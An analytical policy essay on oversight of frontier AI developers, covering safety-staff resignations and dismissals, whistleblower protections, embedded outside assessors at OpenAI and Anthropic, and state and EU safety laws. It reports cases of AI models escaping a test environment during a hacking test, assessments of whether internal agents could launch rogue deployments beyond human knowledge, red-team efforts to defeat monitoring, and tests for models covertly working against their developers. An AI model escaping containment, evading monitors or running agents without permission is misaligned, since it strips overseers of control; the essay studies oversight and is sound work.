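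Mowshowitz reports that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly what he had done to get fired. Two years later, Korbak seems not to have been told as much.

### What does a resignation reveal?

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by choice and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, and that its approach to safety begins with "unimpeded optimism" that it can solve problems as they come up. He called for AI companies to use more safety expertise from other fields. He also argued that before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

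OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, Mint reported. It also said that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence for this, but Robinson's complaint was about the pace of the launches that went ahead.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face incident. He warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Lawmakers took notice, and both Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI development, a response that an internal memo would have been very unlikely to produce.

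An employee who resigns shows the public that someone with inside knowledge was worried enough to give up a well-paid job. This is stronger evidence of sincerity than a critical comment in a meeting, which involves much less sacrifice. Robinson's departure is especially informative because he oversaw the documents that outsiders use to judge OpenAI's models.

People who resign usually still have to keep the company's secrets, so the public hears their conclusions without most of the evidence. Internal dissent tends to be more specific. An evaluator can object to one test of one model while there is still time to change the decision, whereas someone who resigns is often objecting to the direction of the whole company.

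Resignations are also a poor guide to how many employees disagree. Outsiders don't see the critics who stay, and satisfied employees seldom write essays about being satisfied. Each critic who resigns also leaves one fewer inside the company. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024, well before the company had to decide whether to release any of the 2025 and 2026 models discussed here.

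### Who can legally blow the whistle?

American employers can generally fire people without giving a reason, unless the real reason is illegal. Whistleblower laws make it illegal to retaliate against people for certain reports. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect only people who report violations of the law, though New York is an exception. This is a problem for AI evaluators because many of the dangers they look for are not yet illegal.

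| | California's SB 53 | EU law | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Protection for reports about the AI Act since August 2026 | Still pending in early November 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, self-employed contractors, and people working for contractors and suppliers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
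| What they may report | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | Violations of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Internal channels and public authorities; the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues who can act |
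| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs |

In the U.S. Congress, Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley sought the Senate's unanimous consent to speed up the original bill, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

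Consultants would get uneven protection. SB 53 covers only employees. The federal bill would also protect a freelance risk analyst whom a developer pays directly. But it defines an employer as whoever pays the person for the work, so an analyst at a consulting firm would apparently be protected against retaliation by the firm but not by the developer. If the developer cancelled the firm's contract in response to a warning, the analyst would probably have no claim against the developer. EU law gives consultants the broadest protection of the three because it covers people who work for a developer's contractors.

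Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside assessors or journalists as recipients of protected reports. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported that, after the October dismissals, Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". Korbak's conversations with METR probably don't count as whistleblowing in the legal sense. His warnings inside the company might, if he had reasonable cause to believe that losing the ability to see the models' reasoning created a danger that SB 53 covers.

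Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, an employee in that position would first have to show that the protected warning contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A company that claimed the employee had mishandled information would therefore have to support that claim with evidence, which OpenAI has not had to do in public.

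### Reporting a lawful but badly reasoned release

If an evaluator believes that a release was legal but that the reasoning behind it was poor, their protection would depend largely on whether they also believe the model is dangerous.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The analyst in the earlier example, who faced a 2.8% chance of a $10 billion harm, could meet the size requirement if the harm came from a single incident. But the risk must also be "material", and a company's lawyers would surely argue that a 2.8% chance is not material.

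The federal bill would set a lower threshold, because a danger can be substantial and specific without threatening a catastrophe. An evaluator who warned the government that a model might break out of its test environment would therefore probably be protected. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident as an example, since it is unclear whether current law would have protected someone who had predicted it.

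Both help much less if the evaluator objects only to the reasoning. METR thought the argument in Anthropic's automated research section was inadequate but the risk was very low. An employee who agreed would have no danger to report to a regulator. SB 53 might still help if the company had also broken its published framework or made a materially misleading statement about a catastrophic risk. The survey answer that Anthropic miscounted could have raised the question of whether it had made such a statement, although one answer out of 16 may not have been material.

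EU law fits this case better. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a careless assessment may itself be a breach. If so, the release was unlawful and the evaluator could report it. But many of these evaluators work in California, and one who lost a job there might struggle to get a court in Dublin or Paris to hear the claim.

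## How independent are the outside assessors let inside?

An employee who thinks a release is a mistake has usually seen the evidence, but may lose their job for sharing it. Outside assessors have no job at the company to lose, but until 2026 they rarely saw much beyond the model itself. Developers have now started to give a few of them desks, company laptops and access to internal records.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically while working in its offices.

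An assessor can have excellent access and still not be independent. The AEF-1 standard, from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for credible outside evaluation. In Charnock and colleagues' summary, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on the result. Several arrangements that developers made in 2026 fail at least one of these conditions.

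### From testing the model to visiting the company

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it coordinated outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, and the testers used their own methods. In most outside tests, at OpenAI and elsewhere, the assessor sends the model questions through an external interface and studies the answers.

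Testing a model over the internet can show how it responds to requests, but reveals much less about how the company uses it. A remote assessor can't find out whether staff read the alerts from their monitoring system, or whether an AI agent has passwords it doesn't need.

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. But METR's public account describes no formal procedure for cases where Anthropic declined to fix a problem.

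That exercise fed into METR's Frontier Risk Report, which came out of a wider pilot that also included Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company shared its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and answered a long questionnaire about how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company, asked the company which non-public information METR could publish, and wrote the public report itself. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March, but could not have made them highly robust.

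The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But METR let any company withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its information. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have left without the public knowing it had taken part. The companies could also redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed redactions only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

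METR was unusually frank about why it accepted these terms. It wrote that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies had influenced both the silent exit option and its fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, but its account is direct evidence that an assessor's need for future access affects what the public gets to read.

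### Two engagements at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI twice in July and August 2026, each time for a different purpose and on different terms.

In one outside assessment, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood investigated why OpenAI's models had behaved as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI initially gave them two days on site. It later agreed to two more visits, for a total of six days, so that they could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier drafts of their report. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

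The investigators also had far more material than three people could read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, missing key details or very hard to understand. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. The investigators still published a detailed report on their methods and evidence, the limits on their access and the significance of the redactions.

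The other engagement was a pilot review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. They found several previously unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and security controls. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

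OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public received a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the review ended. METR and Redwood had agreed to these terms in advance. They had also agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that they could not independently disclose what it redacted. Readers of the summary therefore can't tell whether a detail is missing because it was trivial or because OpenAI removed it.

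The incident investigators published a detailed report despite poor access, while the pilot reviewers could publish little even though they had much better access. The public therefore can't tell from an announcement of "deep access" how much it will learn from the assessors.

### Anthropic's three levels

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Reuters reported in October that, in negotiating the terms, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

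Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It has three levels of access:

- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped to develop Anthropic's virology tests, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report.
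- At the second level, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly.
- The third level adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the second. Only METR has it.

Six METR employees now have office space and company hardware at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff can tell them whatever they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The company worries about sharing architecture details because the evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason to.

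Anthropic has also separated the six from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who stay at one company for a long time will lose some independence, and one of their remedies is periodic review of the findings by colleagues who are not embedded. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it may weaken this safeguard, because colleagues can't review the findings properly if they aren't allowed to see the evidence.

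Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in "narrow, predefined categories" (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026, translated from Spanish), and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. METR says the company had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the post, which is much broader than a few narrow categories. The work began before the October announcement, so an earlier agreement probably governed it.

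METR was at least able to publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Under the terms of the OpenAI pilot, METR could not have independently disclosed that anything was missing, and readers might have assumed that the thin public evidence was all METR had.

### OpenAI's four assessors

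OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a different task.

Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The design is sensible because evidence could disprove any of the four. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include a list of the questions it could not assess.

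METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model gets rewards for succeeding at tasks). METR can choose its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on the assessment's scope.

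Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to look for behaviours like deception and manipulation. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises insights for the public as well as the company, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two also intend to run an eight-week follow-up in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions to release models. That would be particularly valuable, because an outsider could then see what happens to findings after evaluators report them.

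Goodfire is harder to count as an outside assessor. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but it would have to be very careful about conflicts of interest if it were judging a client that had recently wanted to buy it.

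### What employees can tell Apollo

OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If an employee OpenAI has not chosen approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to raise a concern privately is therefore worse off than one OpenAI has chosen.

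Apollo needs either independent proof or OpenAI's formal confirmation, called an attestation, before it publishes what an employee says. For example, if a researcher said that a monitoring system was off during part of a training run, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records.

The rule is reasonable because employees misremember things and repeat rumours, and because an attestation commits the company to a statement that others can later hold against it. The rule works much less well when an employee describes a conversation. If a manager told a researcher in person to ignore an alert, Apollo may find no record of it, and the company would have to confirm a story that would embarrass it.

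The table compares four of the arrangements.

| | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | Pilot review at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic, since October | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six days over three visits | 21 July to 11 August | Ongoing | Four months |
| Staff | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood | Six | Six |
| Documents and systems | No queries to the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data | Internal code and documentation | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, with three excluded categories | Code, data, training records and intermediate models relevant to the agreed claims |
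| Employees | Staff working on OpenAI's own investigation | Some technical staff | Staff may share information freely outside the excluded categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Pay | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR takes no money from AI companies | METR takes no money from AI companies | Not reported |
| Publication | Detailed report | Broad summary | METR's own reports, with no veto for Anthropic | Two reports; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof |
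| Redaction rights | Any non-public information beyond the agreed description of scope and terms | Sensitive information | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Can the assessor disclose redactions? | Yes | Not independently | Yes, and can dispute them | Yes, and can explain their effect |

### Is this employee-like access?

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November terms were much narrower. Only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who could talk about company information only with pre-approved colleagues.

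Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments, which was a central purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's proposal. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, recalls that in his last week there he saw outside assessors negotiate over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why the assessors had to negotiate at all, given Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer. Balesni has an obvious grievance against the company, but the published terms support his view that they fall short of the promise.

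OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

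Ahmad's point is somewhat persuasive. Apollo probably needs intermediate versions of a model and its training records, which it will get, more than it needs the whole company's Slack messages. Narrow terms are also normal in a pilot. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it might look bad, and Apollo called the arrangement an ambitious first step.

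But OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and Apollo may struggle to check those reasons without seeing the information. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse for the limits on conversations. A month earlier, Anthropic had let its staff talk to METR's team with only a few subjects off limits, and METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees. OpenAI is doing something useful that nobody required it to do in this form, but it has not yet done what Altman promised.

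In September, ten days after the promise, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessment. They included time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company's safety argument is weak, because publishing that finding wouldn't help an attacker.

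### Can six people cover a large laboratory?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He would still rather have METR's six-person team at Anthropic than not. But he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results that employee-level access brings, while also trying to design their own tests. Large banks, by contrast, have teams of resident examiners who rotate and can draw on decades of experience.

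The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's argument, since the records of a single incident overwhelmed three people. A small team can still find important problems. In three weeks at Anthropic, one person found weaknesses that the company had missed, while examining only part of the monitoring system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps as few as two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, although a government agency supports them.

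An example with invented figures shows how much a small team can find. Suppose a company has five serious problems scattered at random across its systems, and the assessors have time to examine a tenth of those systems. If they recognise every problem they come across, they have about a 41% chance of finding at least one and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five. The company should take any serious problem they report seriously, however small the team was. But readers learn fairly little if the assessors report nothing, because this would happen 59% of the time even at a company with five serious problems.

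The calculation assumes that the assessors choose what to examine. A company that doesn't know in advance what they will pick has a reason to keep everything in order. If the company chooses instead, it can steer them towards systems it has already cleaned up, and a clean report would mean even less. METR's freedom to choose what it examines at Anthropic may therefore matter more than the size of its team. Apollo has the same number of people, but its work is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods.

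Employees can make a small team of assessors much more effective by telling it where to look. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots, which is another reason OpenAI's approved list is a serious restriction.

A company can also introduce a new model or change its monitoring the day after a fixed-term review ends. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, though they accept shorter periodic reviews as a temporary substitute. Continuous assessments would require more assessors than currently seem to be available.

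### Who holds the assessors to account?

METR has the clearest financial position. It takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. So it appears to meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on commercial ties.

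METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this would probably force METR to step aside if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would usually have a conflict of interest. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

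Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR is not a meaningful check at all. METR has called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, exposed a miscounted survey answer and said that a public risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. Friendships with people at Anthropic evidently did not prevent these criticisms. But the public sees only the criticism METR decided to publish, and METR has said it sometimes held back for the sake of its relationships.

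The point about revocable access is harder to answer, because although Anthropic can't veto a report, it chose METR and apparently could decline to host it again. METR would also lose more if the arrangement ended. Anthropic would face some bad publicity, but METR would lose the information it needs to do this kind of work. That gives METR a reason to be selective about which disagreements it pursues, even when it controls every word it publishes.

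Assessors may also have worked for a developer before, or hope to one day. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods, during which an assessor can't join the company they assessed or one of its competitors. They also suggest rotating assessors between reviews and requiring them to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. But with rotation, a new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and cooling-off periods make recruitment harder. Excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would probably leave too few people who can do the job. OpenAI's written protocols for its four assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

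Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, or depend on it financially or operationally. Its agreement with the consulting company Accenture, announced in September, is hard to reconcile with this standard. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards as an embedded evaluator. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly.

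The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the money as funding for building capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it more loosely as an investment in AI safety. Neither description specifies how much of Anthropic's $1 billion will go to Accenture. Even if all of it did, $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so Accenture could afford to lose the contract. Losing it might matter more to the people who run Faculty, a much smaller business within Accenture.

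Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, because Accenture understands how organisations use AI in practice. But this work also gives Accenture an interest in Anthropic's products being available and well regarded. Faculty may still do good work, and it has tested models for other leading developers, but it would have trouble meeting the forum's condition that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties. Faculty looks more like a hired consultant than an outside assessor, in the terms used for the other firms that help Anthropic with its tests.

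Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. In the long run it wants the state or a pooled fund to pay, which would make an assessor's income depend less on whether the developer is satisfied. It has also kept the Accenture agreement non-exclusive and discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own resources. Even with a pooled fund, assessors with a reputation for leniency might get more invitations if developers could still choose who assesses them.

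SecureBio can't publish its review of Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons chapter without the company's approval, so it lacks the full editorial control that the forum's conditions require. Caution is more justified here than in most fields, because a careless sentence about a weapon could help someone build one. But a right to redact dangerous details would address that risk, and a right to block the whole review also lets Anthropic suppress a conclusion that its analysis is poor. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

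An assessor can also be wrong. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before influenced a public debate about whether to slow AI development. Other researchers can criticise the reasoning METR has published, but they can't check how it interpreted the redacted evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers can check this, but they work for the company METR was assessing.

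## What do law and official commitments require?

METR works inside Anthropic with the company's permission, which Anthropic can withdraw more easily than it could opt out of a law. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on how AI developers must handle catastrophic risk, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers under similar rules. These laws require companies to assess danger and publish something about it, but they contain very little about the people who do the assessing.

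### What the states require of developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied most of its structure. The strictest duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, how they use outside assessors, and how they review their assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house.

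California lets each company choose its own thresholds, but a company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. A company can still drop a promise by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also chooses which promises to put in the legal document. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance framework, which Nathan Calvin criticised as weaker than its main policy.

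When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. The summaries can be very short, and the developer doesn't have to disclose who made the judgements, what staff recommended or whether anyone disagreed.

The duty also depends on what SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk. The harm must reach a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Faster AI research is not on the list, so the dispute over whether Anthropic's models had doubled its pace of progress was about a danger the law doesn't directly cover, although faster research could lead to one that it does.

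The definition makes a limited allowance for marginal risk by excluding information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer can discount weapons advice already in textbooks, but the exclusion would not cover harm that people could do with a rival's model, as in the worked example. The developer might still argue that its own model did not "materially" contribute to the harm.

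California requires developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months. A developer can set a different reasonable schedule on its own in California, but needs the state agency's agreement in New York and Illinois. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so officials get information that the public doesn't, though only through the developer's own summary.

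SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exception probably protects a lot of weak analysis. If an analyst honestly put too much trust in a test, the company would be in breach only if the mistake was unreasonable.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Even for the smallest company in the top tier, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. In the worked example, a company that counted only its own share of the harm would lower its threshold for waiting from 20% to 19.9% even if it was certain to pay the penalty, and it would probably worry more about bad publicity.

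The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties of up to $3 million for each repeat violation. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that may add reporting and publication requirements, so the office could perhaps ask for more of the reasoning behind a release without needing a new law. The final act omits the third-party audits that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

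All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is killed or injured. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of hacking ability and caused no reported injuries, so it isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report it.

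| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Underlying AI Act duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| What the company must assess | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | As in California | As in California | Systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
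| What it must publish | Framework; summaries of assessments and results | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What government receives | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | As in New York, plus the redacted audit | The framework, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents |
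| Who must sign | Nobody | Nobody | The lead outside auditor | Nobody in particular |
| Who audits | Nobody | Nobody | An independent auditor hired by the developer | No annual audit, but outside evaluators must test models, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

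### The European code

In the EU, the AI Act imposes the duties. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act.

The code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. In it, the company must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion, how it decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders' input informed that decision. This is closer to disclosing the advice behind a release than anything the three American states require, but the public gets a summary at most.

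The chapter also requires signatories to build evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger they are testing for, and it lists the kinds of research record or work experience that would qualify someone. It describes a healthy risk culture as one in which staff can challenge decisions and the people who assess risk have enough independence and suitable incentives to do so without bias. A large equity stake seems hard to reconcile with that description, but the chapter doesn't ban analysts from holding equity.

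The AI Office can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers matter more than the published summaries because they would let an official compare the company's report with the work it is based on.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit. SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

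The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer's auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

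The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law and list everyone who worked on the audit, with any conflicts of interest. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. An auditor could therefore examine whether someone like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can stop a release in practice. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

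The main weakness is that this audit covers only compliance. If a developer's framework calls for a staff survey and the developer runs one as flawed as the one METR criticised at Anthropic, the auditor could confirm that the survey took place, but it is much less clear that they would have to object to its questions. A framework that promised rigorous analysis would give the auditor more to check, which gives the developer a reason to promise less.

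The annual schedule is also a problem. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an annual auditor would mostly examine decisions about models the company had already replaced. The developer still picks the auditor, and the act doesn't define "financial interest", which leaves open whether Accenture could audit Anthropic while the two companies are jointly investing in embedded evaluation.

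### Rules for the assessors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about the people and organisations that check AI systems. Neither has much practical effect yet.

SB 813 (text reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026) concerns independent verification organisations, which a government licenses or designates to check AI systems. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating these organisations and develop procedures for suspending them. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An organisation may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on its findings.

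The agency's procedures for suspending or terminating a designation must take account of misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor documentation and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. These procedures resemble professional discipline, which in-house evaluators don't face.

SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire a designated organisation. Its main incentive to do so is that if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that met the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive. A designated organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to publish what it found at any particular company.

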